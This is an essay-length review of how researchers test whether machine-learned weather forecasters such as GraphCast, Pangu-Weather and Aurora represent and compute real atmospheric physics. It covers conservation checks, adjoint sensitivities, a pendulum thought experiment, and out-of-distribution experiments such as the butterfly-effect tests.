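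*DECODE* (2026) warns that the models writing the descriptions are prone to unfaithful explanations. It also discusses feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions where another feature activates instead. Someone who examines features one at a time will miss these exceptions. In GraphCast, checking the cyclone feature against a complete list of storms would reveal any storms for which it is inactive.

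Some concepts outside meteorology are at least as easy to check as the position of a storm, such as whether a word begins with S or whether a sum is correct. But honesty, intent and many of the other concepts that safety researchers care about are harder to check.

Researchers can know the complete truth about a network if they build it to a known design. Tracr, for example, converts a short program into transformer weights. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, object that the result barely resembles a trained network, since most of its weights are zero and no two concepts are stored in the same numbers. They trained 86 networks that are more realistic. During training, they swapped internal values between two inputs, rewarded each network for changing its output exactly as the known program would, and penalised it if parts outside the intended design affected the output.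 Researchers can use these networks to tell good interpretability methods from bad ones, but each network performs one small task and has too few features to show the overlap that sparse autoencoders are meant to untangle.

Researchers can test autoencoders on made-up data with known features instead of data from a network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 of the directions present in each sample. Three autoencoder designs recovered almost none of the true directions, even though they reproduced roughly 70% of the variation in the data. A fourth, the type that MacMillan and Ouellette used on GraphCast, recovered nearly all of them in one version of the test. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found a similar problem on a larger synthetic benchmark, where one design improved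 its reconstruction without learning the true features.

Learned forecasters fall between these cases. Researchers know only part of the truth about them, but the forecasters are working networks that perform a difficult task.

### Five independent checks

The simplest check compares a feature with a record of events. MacMillan and Ouellette used maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air. If a supposed tropical cyclone feature is active where there is no such cyclone, or inactive where there is one, its label is wrong or incomplete. The researchers worried that the feature might respond only to strong vorticity, in which case it should also be active in ordinary mid-latitude storms, which the maps don't mark as tropical cyclones. The markings are still human judgements about weather data, so this check is closer to the language-model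 case than it first appears. The National Hurricane Center's best tracks are more independent because they also draw on aircraft and satellite observations.

Comparing features with measurements the network never receives is a stricter test. GraphCast has no sea-ice variable, yet MacMillan and Ouellette found two features that follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic ice. They caution that this is only a correlation. Ice grows and shrinks every year, so a feature that tracked the season would follow it too. Even a GraphCast with random weights has features with a yearly cycle. Years with unusually little ice for the season could show whether the two features track the ice or just the season.

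These comparisons can refute representation claims only.

**Conservation laws and balances.** These can catch a forecast that no atmosphere could produce. On surfaces of constant pressure, conservation of mass requires

∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y + ∂ω/∂p = 0

where ω is the vertical velocity, expressed as the rate at which the air's pressure changes as it rises or sinks. Most learned forecasters are free to break this rule.

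Balances are most useful after an intervention. Suppose someone claims that a feature represents a whole hurricane, and amplifying it raises the wind from 50 to 60 m/s at a point 50 km from the centre, at 20° latitude. Gradient wind balance then requires the pressure surface there to become about 43% steeper. If the slope hardly changed, the feature would control the wind but not the whole hurricane. MacMillan and Ouellette ran this kind of test and point out that later layers may repair a clumsy edit, so a balanced result might reflect the network's ability to recover from the edit rather than the quality of the feature.

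A blurred forecast can also pass the test too easily, because departures from geostrophic balance occur mostly at small scales and smoothing reduces them. Beylich and colleagues therefore smooth ERA5 to match each network before comparing the two. They also apply the test to the partial forecasts that they decode after each block, so it can provide evidence about the network's procedure. For example, if a network restores balance in a final correction, its early partial forecasts should be out of balance.

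**Sensitivities from a physics-based model.** Let J be a quantity in the forecast, such as the pressure at a storm's centre in two days, and let x₀ be the present state of the atmosphere. The sensitivity ∂J/∂x₀ gives the change in J for a small change in each of today's temperatures, winds and humidities. Meteorologists calculate it with an adjoint, a program that works backwards from the forecast through a linearised version of the physics-based model. The software used to train a neural network can calculate the same derivative for the network, and researchers can compare the two sets of sensitivities.

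A mismatch between the inputs a network relies on and the physical causes of a storm would count against the claim that the network predicts the storm from those causes. Some mismatches would be hard to dispute. Sound travels roughly 7,000 km in six hours, and no influence travels through the air much faster. If a six-hour forecast depended on the wind 10,000 km away, the network would be using that wind only as a clue, since it could not have affected the forecast weather in time.

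*WP-MIP* (2026) notes that modellers already look for such sensitivities when they develop physics-based models. The project compares physics-based, learned and hybrid models, so researchers can look for them in all three. But an adjoint is accurate only for small changes over short periods, and it inherits the errors of its physics-based model. Where a network forecasts better than that model, the network's sensitivities might also be more accurate, and a disagreement between the two wouldn't show which is wrong.

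Researchers can start a network from an artificial state for which theory predicts the outcome. For instance, they might add a steady source of heat to a calm tropical atmosphere and see whether the expected pattern of waves spreads out from it. No such state occurs in ERA5, so a network that only matched today's weather to similar past days would probably get the outcome wrong. This is one of the few checks that can distinguish such matching from something closer to solving the equations, though a failure might only mean that the input was too unlike the training data.

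Theory also predicts how small errors grow and how energy moves between large and small scales. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tests four networks against both predictions, with mixed results.

But researchers have to know the correct outcome. In *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026), researchers gave four networks perfect values for one variable partway through a 60-day forecast, then checked whether the other variables improved, as they would in a real atmosphere. For decades, scientists had assumed that this kind of correction mostly fails in the tropics, but it worked there in two of the networks. The researchers took this as support for a 1969 prediction that had fallen out of favour. Someone who trusted the later consensus could have read the same result as a fault in the networks.

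Researchers can use a physics-based simulator to produce weather for a world that never existed, then test a network on that world. If they also train the network on the simulator's output, they know exactly which rules generated its training data, including the formulas for clouds.

*Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three networks built to stand in for the convection part of a climate model. All three learned from a simulated planet covered in ocean. One had no physical constraints, another was penalised in training for breaking conservation laws, and the third had layers that enforced those laws. The unconstrained network was the most accurate in the climate it had trained on. In a climate 4 degrees warmer, it did worse than both of the others, and its average squared violation of the conservation laws rose from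 about 460 to about 300,000 W²/m⁴. Tests in the original climate alone would have favoured the network that did worst in the warmer one. Checking a network against conservation laws in a new climate can refute the claim that it has learned a rule that holds beyond its training data.

### Explanations traced to a component

A claim can pass all five checks without identifying which part of the network is responsible for what. O'Loughlin and colleagues, who include philosophers and climate scientists, think researchers should expect claims to do so, as climate modellers already do. They distinguish three levels of understanding. Instrumental understanding is knowing how well a model performs. Statistical understanding is knowing how its outputs relate to its inputs. Component-level understanding is being able to identify which part of the model makes it work well or badly.

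Most explanation methods in climate science only describe statistical relationships between a model's inputs and its predictions. A typical one produces a heat map of the inputs that most influenced a prediction. O'Loughlin and colleagues give the example of a network that adds local detail to coarse climate data. Its heat maps showed that it relied mainly on air temperature at several heights to predict temperatures near the ground in North America. A sound calculation and a shortcut that happens to work could both use these seemingly sensible inputs and produce the same map. The methods also contradict one another. In one interview study, 84% of practitioners said they ran into such disagreements in their daily work.

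A case from 1995 shows what the higher standard involves. Several atmospheric models implied that the ocean carried heat northward in part of the Southern Hemisphere, instead of towards the South Pole. Researchers suspected the models' treatment of clouds, because models of that period differed widely in how clouds affected radiation. When they replaced the simulated effects with observed ones and recalculated, the heat flow turned poleward. This substitution identified clouds as the faulty part, whereas a heat map might have shown only that they mattered. The finding also made physical sense, because clouds affect how much sunlight reaches the sea.

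Modellers can also use this kind of knowledge to repair their models. When the climate model CESM2 became unstable in simulations of the last ice age, researchers went back to an earlier scheme for cloud droplets and ice. The model then behaved normally, and the researchers found incorrect particle concentrations in the newer scheme.

The same approach has worked on a learned forecaster that became unstable in forecasts longer than about ten days. Its developers traced the problem to a mathematical operation that treats the globe as a flat sheet with joined edges and so mishandles the poles. With a version suited to a sphere, the network stayed stable for up to a year. The developers had put that operation in the network and knew what it did, whereas nobody designed GraphCast's cyclone feature. But O'Loughlin and colleagues also accept components that researchers discover after training,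 such as groups of neurons in an image generator that control whether trees appear.

The nearest equivalent of the 1995 substitution for GraphCast would be to replace its internal state during a forecast with the state it has when given the true weather. Gu and Last tried something similar on seven hurricanes. For each storm, they averaged the difference between the two states over the other six and added it to the model's state during the forecast. This reduced the error in central pressure for five of the seven. Using each storm's own difference should have worked better but helped only four, and they call the test inconclusive.

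Climate models don't fully meet the standard either. Their parts interact so strongly that the whole doesn't behave as a simple sum of its parts, which O'Loughlin and colleagues call "fuzzy" modularity. They therefore treat component-level understanding as a matter of degree and recommend building physical knowledge into networks from the start, which makes that understanding easier to achieve.

### What the argument requires

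For a learned forecaster, the known truth is about the atmosphere rather than the network itself, as it would be for a toy network. The argument therefore depends on the known physics bearing on what the forecaster's network computes.

If some rounds of GraphCast's message passing calculate the slope of a pressure surface, physics can be used to show that an account of those rounds is false. If the network calculates winds another way, the balance checks can still test its forecasts, but not an account of how it made them. Gu and Last's mesh feature shows that at least part of a network can lack a known atmospheric quantity to check it against.

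The argument requires some of the network's internal quantities to correspond to physical ones and to affect each other roughly as the equations of motion describe. Enough of them must do so that a wrong explanation of the network would lead to wrong predictions about what happens when someone changes those quantities. The network doesn't have to solve the equations step by step.

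## The case that the networks may not compute the known physics

A sceptic can argue that physicists' knowledge of the atmosphere's equations doesn't help anyone understand the network. The equations give the rate at which the air is changing at one instant, whereas GraphCast predicts the change over six hours from two snapshots that leave out individual clouds. No textbook has an equation for making that prediction. A rule that works on incomplete snapshots may also look very different from the rules for the air itself, and researchers explore this possibility with coarse-graining experiments.

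Tempest and colleagues also point out that developers optimise the network to reproduce a dataset, without regard to prior physical knowledge. Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* that such training favours any relationship that improves the prediction, whether it is a known mechanism, a real regularity that nobody has noticed, or a shortcut that happens to work on the training data. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate while relying on different relationships.

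### Three ways to predict a pendulum

Suppose a pendulum one metre long never swings more than 5 degrees from the vertical, and the task is to predict its angle θ and angular speed v a tenth of a second ahead. A physicist would step the equation dv/dt = −(g/L) sin θ forward in tiny intervals, where L is the pendulum's length. A clerk could record about 800,000 combinations of angle and speed, spaced a hundredth of a degree apart, along with what the pendulum did next, and look up the nearest one. A statistician might notice that a suitably scaled graph of speed against angle is a circle, and that the pendulum moves about 18 degrees around it every tenth of a second. Fitting this rotation to the records gives

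new θ = 0.951 θ + 0.098 v

new v = −0.964 θ + 0.951 v

All three methods predict the angle to within a hundredth of a degree, so nobody could tell from the predictions which method produced them. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence does not determine which explanation is correct.

A probe wouldn't settle the matter, because it would find the pull of gravity in every method, although only the physicist's method calculates it. Every method contains θ, and for such small swings the pull of gravity on the pendulum is proportional to θ to within 0.2%. None of the statistician's four numbers is the strength of gravity. The 0.964, for example, depends on gravity, the pendulum's length and the size of the time step.

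If someone releases the pendulum from 90 degrees, only the physicist's equation still works. The clerk's nearest entry, a swing of about 5 degrees, is useless. The statistician's rotation keeps the period at 2.0 seconds, but the real period has lengthened to about 2.4. After six and a half seconds, the statistician's prediction is half a cycle ahead of the pendulum.

GraphCast can't be a lookup table of whole weather maps, because one input state contains about 236 million numbers, over six times the number of trainable parameters in the network. But it applies the same small networks at every node, so it could have stored typical local patterns and what usually follows them. Or, like the fitted rotation, it could have learned a compact rule that works over the range of weather in ERA5 but isn't the law behind that weather.

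### Physical consistency without dynamical fidelity

Conservation laws and force balances would rule out many wrong rules, but Lassen and colleagues show how much room they leave. They write the true dynamics as dx/dt = F(x), where x is the state of the system and F is the rule that gives its rate of change. Each physical check is a condition on F. A complete set of checks would identify F exactly, but in practice researchers can test only some of them, a set that the paper calls J. Other rules may pass the same checks, and the paper measures how wrong such a rule could be:

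R_J(F) = the largest possible ‖F̃ − F‖ among all rules F̃ that pass the checks in J

Adding a valid check can never make this number bigger. But nothing guarantees that it becomes small, and it can be infinite.

Their counterexample is an idealised pendulum with position q and momentum p, where dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q. Its energy is ½(q² + p²). Starting from q = 1 and p = 0, its state travels around a circle once every 2π units of time. A model that multiplies both rates of change by a constant λ travels around the same circle at λ times the speed. It conserves energy exactly and preserves the circle's symmetry, so it passes every conservation check. Yet after time t, the distance between its state and the true one is 2|sin((λ − 1)t/2)|. With λ = 1.05, the model's state is on the opposite side of the circle from the true one after the pendulum has completed ten cycles.

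Conversely, a model can pass a test of timing and fail the conservation check. One that damps position and momentum equally keeps exactly the right period but loses energy. Passing one test therefore doesn't show that a model would pass the other.

Lassen and colleagues also consider budgets, which compare the change in some quantity over an interval with what the true dynamics would have added or removed. A budget for q would detect the fast pendulum. But budgets only cover totals, so a budget still balances if a model moves air too quickly in the first half of a step and too slowly in the second, or puts the air in the wrong part of the region.

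If a learned forecaster had the same fault as the fast pendulum, the fault would be hard to detect from its maps. If it ran 5% fast, its five-day forecast would show the weather due six hours later. Leaving aside the daily cycle of heating, the winds and pressures on each map would be in proper balance even though every forecast was wrong. Real networks have a related problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* reports that some purely data-driven forecasters have realistic total energy but don't transfer it realistically between large and small scales.

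Lassen and colleagues looked for such failures in GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another learned forecaster, FengWu. They studied the winter circulation around the Arctic at a height of roughly 16 to 20 km, which meteorologists summarise with an index called the Northern Annular Mode. From 46 winters of ERA5, they took 772 starting times when the index was near its average. They then searched for earlier conditions, such as strong planetary waves rising from below, that distinguished these cases by what the index did next. Of more than four million combinations of conditions, 672 passed their tests for reliability. Each combination defines a group of starting times, and a faithful network started from those times should reproduce the index's average path for that group.

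FengWu had the smallest temperature and wind errors at every range, but by day ten its errors on the group averages were the largest of the three. Over days six to ten, its temperature error averaged 1.76 degrees, compared with 2.17 for Pangu-Weather. But its error on the group averages was 0.15 standard deviations of the index, compared with 0.09 for Pangu-Weather. The gap was wider when the index fell sharply, with errors of 0.33 for FengWu and 0.15 for Pangu-Weather.

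FengWu may do poorly there because of the familiar smoothing rather than because it fails to represent the waves. In those cases its individual forecasts of the index were more accurate than GraphCast's, although its group averages were worse. A network that consistently understated large changes would show the same pattern. Lassen and colleagues also caution that the relationships are predictive and may not be causal. Some of these relationships depend on up to 30 days of earlier weather, which the networks don't receive, so a mismatch may only mean that the networks lack the necessary information.

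Even a perfect score on this test would not answer the sceptic's main point, because dynamical fidelity concerns the path a forecast follows, not the computation that produces it. For example, the physicist, the clerk and the statistician all reproduce the small swings of the pendulum faithfully, though they compute them in different ways.

The proof also assumes that some continuous rule, run for six hours, would produce the network's six-hour jump. Lassen and colleagues note that some jumps can't be produced this way. For instance, no continuous rule on a line can turn every number x into −x, because the points would have to pass through one another. A numerical method with small steps comes extremely close to following a continuous rule, but the long steps of learned forecasters are not guaranteed to, so the network may not contain an equation of motion.

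### Particles in a learned landscape

*The physics of AI weather models* (Craig, Selz and colleagues, 2026) considers the less pessimistic possibility that the networks solve physical equations, but different ones from those in conventional models. The four researchers, the Munich group that worked on decoding GraphCast's intermediate states, begin with evidence that different networks are alike.

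Part of this evidence comes from forecast errors. In slides for a workshop talk on the same work, Craig and colleagues compare five-day forecasts of the height of the 500-hectopascal surface. The global errors of learned forecasters tend to rise and fall together, and they correlate less closely with the errors of physics-based models.

They also compare the networks' internals. Individual activations in GraphCast and Aurora have no common meaning, so the researchers ask instead whether the same pairs of cases are similar inside both networks. Let Kₙₘ be the inner product of one network's internal vectors for cases n and m, which is large when the vectors are similar, and let Lₙₘ be the same for the other network. After subtracting averages, the measure is

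alignment = Σ KₙₘLₙₘ / √(Σ Kₙₘ² × Σ Lₙₘ²)

The measure equals 1 if the two networks have the same pattern of similarities. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the talk uses a version that counts only each case's ten nearest neighbours.

Different versions of GraphCast score about 0.95 against each other. GraphCast and Aurora score about 0.5 in the winter mid-latitudes and 0.8 in the tropics. For comparison, typical values in the slides are 0.06 to 0.22 between language and vision models, and 0.03 to 0.55 between models of molecular structure. The weather model figures, which Craig and colleagues label preliminary, come from single locations in January 2020. The high tropical score may also mean less than it seems, because weather near the equator varies much less from day to day than it does over the daily cycle, and both networks receive the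 time as an input.

From here the argument is mostly conjecture. If a network had infinitely many blocks, their corrections to its internal state would merge into a continuous motion,

dXₙ/ds = v(Xₙ; X₁, …, X_N, s)

where Xₙ is the internal vector at mesh node n and s measures depth in the network, not time in the atmosphere. Craig and colleagues treat each node as a particle whose position is that vector. The particle doesn't travel over the Earth. In GraphCast it moves through a space of 512 dimensions while the network computes a single six-hour step. All the particles follow the same rule and can influence one another at long range, which makes them more like a plasma than an ordinary gas, where molecules interact mainly by colliding.

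Mathematicians have proved that this picture is accurate for certain toy models. It assumes only that a network adds corrections and uses the same weights at every position, so it would apply equally to a language model and by itself implies nothing about weather.

The next step is bolder. Craig and colleagues hypothesise that the particles move downhill on a learned "free energy", which the slides write as

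𝓕 = ∬ W(X, X′) dα dα′ + ∫ V(X) dα + ∫ α log α

Here α is the density of particles, V is a landscape that acts on each particle separately, and W describes how pairs of particles attract or repel each other. The last term makes the particles spread out. The forecast is the arrangement in which they come to rest. Training would have created this free energy function, which is not the energy of the air. The justification is that training and the network's symmetries should favour a direct path from start to finish, and the slides mark this step "not rigorous!"

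The hypothesis has a testable consequence. An object sliding downhill through thick syrup slows as the slope flattens, so the corrections should shrink with depth. If we also assume that the largest corrections are made to the largest weather patterns, the network should settle continent-sized waves before fronts. Craig and colleagues found this order in GraphCast and Aurora.

But the order is weak evidence for the free energy. Beylich and colleagues later found the same progression by decoding the intermediate states, and give a simpler reason to expect it. Most of the atmosphere's variance is at large scales, so a network trained to reduce squared error can reduce it most there. Removing a 50-metre error in a broad wave reduces the squared error a hundred times as much as removing a 5-metre error over the same area. In Aurora, the progression also jumps back to larger scales partway through,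 where the network switches to its coarsest internal grid. The architecture easily explains this jump, which a steady decrease in free energy wouldn't predict.

A sharper test may be possible. In the simplest kind of downhill motion, a small change to one internal number affects the motion of a second exactly as much as the same change to the second affects the motion of the first. Researchers can calculate both effects from a network's derivatives. A large mismatch would rule out the simplest version of the hypothesis, but versions with a different measure of distance, or with a landscape that changes from block to block, might still be true.

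Craig and colleagues do not specify what the internal coordinates mean or how the free energy depends on them. If they are right, a search for textbook quantities inside GraphCast could fail even though the network follows a physical law. Someone would first have to derive the familiar equations from the free energy, much as physicists derive the pressure of a gas from the motion of its molecules.

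### Evidence that links a model to its target

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues more generally, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), that what scientists can understand from a neural network is limited by a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models, not by the model's complexity or opacity. She calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty", and compares neural networks with the toy models that scientists use to explore an idea. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2025) summarises her view as being that a model provides only a "how-possibly" explanation until scientists reduce the link uncertainty. Such an explanation shows how something could come about, which may not be how it does.

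The fitted rotation illustrates half of her point. We can see all four of its numbers, but they don't explain why a pendulum swings. Similarly, making a learned forecaster equally transparent wouldn't by itself explain the weather.

Forecasters compare the networks' output with the real atmosphere every day, so they have excellent evidence of how well the forecasts match the weather. They have far less evidence that any step inside the networks corresponds to an atmospheric process. Even a correct account of GraphCast's steps would therefore leave open whether the atmosphere works the same way.

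Michael Tamir and Elay Shech reply in their chapter *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context* that studying what a network's hidden layers have learned can improve understanding of the phenomenon itself. They also divide link uncertainty into two kinds, because a model can fail empirically or fail to represent its target properly. A learned forecaster could predict the weather well but represent the atmosphere badly. Sullivan maintains in a published response, *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, that machine-learning models can be a route to understanding like other scientific models, but accepts that they differ in starting from data instead of a theory or hypothesis.

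Jensen questions the comparison with toy models and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities in observations without deriving them from underlying causes. Kepler's laws described the orbits of the planets in this way for decades before Newton explained them, and they contained no force of gravity. If learned forecasters are like this, they can be right about the atmosphere without containing the equations of motion. That supports the sceptic, though Kepler's laws were also an excellent check on Newton's theory.

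### Why similar networks might matter

The best reply to the sceptic is that networks of different designs are more alike than one would expect if many computations fit the data equally well. GraphCast and Aurora have quite different designs, and ArchesWeather took roughly a hundredth of the computing effort of either. Yet Beylich and colleagues found that successive blocks in all three improve the forecast in a similar order, with the heights of pressure surfaces becoming accurate early and humidity late. They think this may hint at a universal underlying representation of the atmosphere's dynamics. Together with the alignment scores, this similarity suggests that the data constrain the computation more tightly than the pendulum example implies.

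*On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Weather Prediction* (2026) argues that today's networks behave as learned versions of a physics-based model's time step rather than as general-purpose predictors of sequences. The resemblance lies in how the networks feed each forecast back in to make the next. The clerk's table could be used in the same way, so the resemblance doesn't show that the networks compute the known physics.

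Networks may also be similar for reasons unrelated to physics. These three all learned from ERA5 by reducing similar errors, and all build their forecasts by adding corrections. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026), which tests networks on satellite images of tropical cyclones, warns that two models can "speak the same language" without that language being grounded in physical reality. The seasons could also account for some of the agreement. In *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, Kasteleyn and Lucic found that the seasons are the main influence on how Aurora's internal states are organised, and that extreme storms don't form a separate cluster.

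Researchers could test these alternatives by measuring the alignment between untrained networks, since even a GraphCast with random weights has features that follow the annual cycle. They could also compare a network trained on ERA5 with one of the same design trained on data from a simulated planet with different physics. If the alignment stayed just as high, the physics of the training data couldn't be its cause. A sharp drop would make the alternatives harder to defend.

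Another argument for the data doesn't depend on comparing networks. The pendulum never swung beyond 5 degrees, but ERA5 covers the tropics and the poles, summer and winter, and calm air and hurricanes. If the pendulum records had included swings of every size, the fitted rotation would have failed, because large swings take longer, and the clerk's table would have needed more entries. GraphCast has limited room for such tables, so training it on data this varied favors a general rule.

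That rule might still differ from the physicist's. A fourth person could predict the pendulum by working out its energy, finding the period for that energy, and moving the pendulum the right fraction of the way through its cycle. This works for swings of every size and never calculates the pull of gravity at any moment. Someone who looked for that calculation and didn't find it might wrongly conclude that the method ignores physics. But anyone who knew enough mechanics could derive the relation between energy and period from the equation and check the method's values against it. Nobody yet knows what quantity in GraphCast would correspond to the energy.

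## Whether the forecasters behave physically in situations unlike their training data

The three ways of predicting a pendulum gave the same answer until someone released it from 90 degrees. Several groups have run similar tests on learned forecasters. Some of these tests start from artificial states for which physicists know what should happen next. None of them require access to the network's internals. The networks mostly do well on broad, slow motions and badly on small, fast ones.

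### Disturbances in an average winter

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four experiments on Pangu-Weather. They started from the average of many winters or summers instead of the weather on a particular day. An average contains no individual storms and is smoother than any state in the training data. Pangu-Weather would normally start to change such a state straight away, so they measured the change it made in one step and subtracted it every time:

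x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, N is the network, x̄ is the average state, and f is an extra push, which is zero in three of the experiments. If x starts at x̄ and f is zero, x never changes. Any change must therefore come from a disturbance the researchers added, and they can watch it spread. Nothing in the network's training limits how far an influence can travel in one step, so they expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, but it never did.

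One experiment tested Pangu-Weather by warming the air around Indonesia by a tenth of a degree a day. Theory predicts that winds along the equator will converge on the heated region, with a pair of cyclonic circulations near its western end, one on each side of the equator. Large waves should also spread towards the poles, more strongly in the winter hemisphere. Pangu-Weather produced all of this, and by day 20 the waves had changed the height of the 500 hectopascal surface by more than 100 m in places.

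Another experiment began with a dip in the 500 hectopascal surface east of Japan, which usually precedes a Pacific storm. Within two days a storm formed at the Earth's surface to the east of the dip, as it should. The dip then grew into a train of waves that reached North America by day 4. Storms were much weaker when the experiment started from the summer average.

They also placed weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic. Those less than about 5 hectopascals deep did not intensify, while deeper ones quickly became hurricanes. The stronger ones took a more northward path, as theory predicts. One storm had grown rapidly before, but it died out when the researchers removed all the water vapour.

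The remaining experiment was the hardest. It lowered the 500 hectopascal surface by 100 m in one region and changed nothing else, which left a hollow with no wind around it. Air should start to flow into the hollow, turn right under the Coriolis force, and end up blowing along the height contours while the hollow partly fills. After one hour, Pangu-Weather's forecast had a wind of about 5 m/s blowing inward. For comparison, a slope of 100 m over 1,000 km would accelerate still air to about 3.5 m/s in that time. After three hours, the wind had reached 10 m/s and turned clockwise. After six hours, it blew almost parallel to the contours, and the hollow was 58 m deep. At the equator, where the Coriolis force vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.

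Hakim (2024) concluded in a conference talk that the network had learned "real physics, not just statistical pattern matching". The hurricane and storm experiments only weakly support that conclusion. Pangu-Weather trained on 39 years of weather, which include many Pacific dips that became storms and many Atlantic lows that did or didn't become hurricanes. The researchers also built the test disturbances from statistical relationships in ERA5, so each one resembled a typical case. A network that matched local patterns to similar ones in the past could have passed these tests. It could even have got the dry hurricane right, because hurricanes don't form in very dry air.

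Pattern matching is a much less convincing explanation for the response to the hollow. ERA5 contains almost no deep hollows without wind, and a network that only made unfamiliar inputs look more like familiar ones would have put a balanced wind around the hollow immediately. But Pangu-Weather first produced a wind that blew across the contours. It also uses separately trained networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and the outputs of three of them matched successive stages of one process.

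Hakim and Masanam compared the results with theory and earlier studies, not with a physics-based model run from the same starting states. They describe the agreement as qualitative, if not quantitative, so a network that produced the right pattern at the wrong strength could still have passed.

### What storm Xynthia depended on

Researchers can also calculate which disturbances affect a network's forecast most, and compare the result with an adjoint's. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* for Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in Europe in February 2010. They used a network from the FourCastNet family and calculated how the energy of the winds over the Bay of Biscay, 36 hours ahead, depended on each part of the starting state. An earlier study had made the same calculation with the adjoint of a physics-based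 model.

In the physics-based model, the winds depended most on a filament of moist air about 40 km wide, stretching from west of the Azores towards Portugal. More moisture in the filament and less on either side made the storm stronger. The network's sensitivities formed a similar long band, and its sensitivity to the north-south wind had the same S-shape off Portugal. For longer forecasts the sensitive areas lay further west, which makes sense because the weather there travels east. When the researchers changed the starting state in the direction the sensitivities indicated, the storm's winds strengthened, and the opposite change weakened them by nearly as much.

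The two sets of sensitivities should have looked quite different if the network had predicted the storm from clues with no physical connection to it. They were similar, but they did not match everywhere. The network's sensitivities had lower peaks and were coarser, even though its grid was finer than the physics-based model's 45 km grid. Their total over the whole map was still about the same as the physics-based model's, which Baño-Medina and colleagues attribute to small influences from features that should not matter. The network also responded to conditions high in the atmosphere. The researchers know of no physical reason for this and suspect a spurious correlation.

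*Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025), a notice from CW3E, the institute that led the study, proposes using the sensitivities to decide where to take extra observations. A spurious sensitivity could therefore send an aircraft to the wrong place.

The researchers compared the maps by eye, for a single storm, and the two models started from different data and used different measures of humidity. Xynthia was also in the network's training data, but memorising the storm would not let the network predict what a slightly moister Xynthia would have done. The storm made up only 0.01% of the training samples, and it took an unusual path. However, the starting state was real weather from the training period, so the study is more a test of whether the network relies on sensible causes than of whether it handles unfamiliar conditions.

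### Small errors that should grow quickly

Meteorologists who study the limits of forecasting use "butterfly effect" to mean that smaller errors grow faster, a stronger claim than the common meaning, that small errors grow. A tiny difference between two forecasts first grows in thunderstorms, where it can completely rearrange the clouds within 6 to 12 hours. It then spreads outward in waves and settles into the balanced flow. Finally it grows through larger and larger weather systems, until after about two weeks even the broadest patterns are unpredictable.

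This limits how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however good the observations are. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from patterns 1,000 km wide to patterns 2,000 km wide, half as long to spread from 500 km to 1,000 km, and so on for smaller patterns. The total is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, which never exceeds ten days, however small the error was to begin with. If all errors instead doubled every two days, starting with an error a thousand times smaller would add about ten doublings, or 20 days of useful forecast, and further improvement could always add more.

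Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, started Pangu-Weather forecasts from almost identical states and found that the differences grew slowly, with no sign of the butterfly effect. In their 2026 follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, they added Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM, a hybrid in which a conventional program computes the large-scale flow and a network handles unresolved processes. They started each model from five states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. For comparison, they ran ICON, a German physics-based model, on grids from 80 km down to 2.5 km, the last of which is fine enough to represent thunderstorms directly.

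None of the six reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. In some, tiny differences did not grow rapidly at first, and there was no limit to predictability. In others, tiny differences did grow quickly, but only because of numerical noise from the calculation. In some cases the noise disappeared when the researchers ran the same network on a different type of processor. Checking only the growth rate would not have revealed the problem in these networks. Selz and Craig suspect that the training data caused the failures, since the networks' size and design made little difference.

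A network can fail this test and still forecast very well. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect takes over only once the starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. Until then, errors in the large-scale pattern dominate from the start. Eos' *AI Meets Its Match* explains that measurement errors are still too large for the effect to limit forecasts. Season-long error scores like the hurricane tallies would therefore not reveal the failure. The failure would matter to a scientist using one of these networks to study how far ahead the weather is predictable, because results from some of them would suggest there is no limit.

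### The spread and energy of ensemble forecasts

Networks that generate ensembles might do better, because their developers train them to produce a realistic spread. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* compares the ensemble versions of NeuralGCM and AIFS, along with GenCast and FourCastNet 3, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It measures the spread in the winds at 500 hectopascals, var(u) + var(v), and splits it by spatial scale.

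The spread grew realistically in all four models for patterns with a wavelength of about 4,000 km or more. The results at 400 km are harder to interpret. ECMWF's ensemble starts with as much spread at that size as it will ever have, so its spread stays constant, and the same was true of AIFS, GenCast and FourCastNet 3. The paper concludes that learned models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors, but these three had no room for such growth in this experiment. Only NeuralGCM started with much less spread at 400 km, under a tenth of ECMWF's, and it did not catch up, but its 1.4-degree grid can barely represent patterns of that size. The paper also cites other evidence on GenCast, a finding by Kim and colleagues that its spread grows too slowly at the smallest and largest scales.

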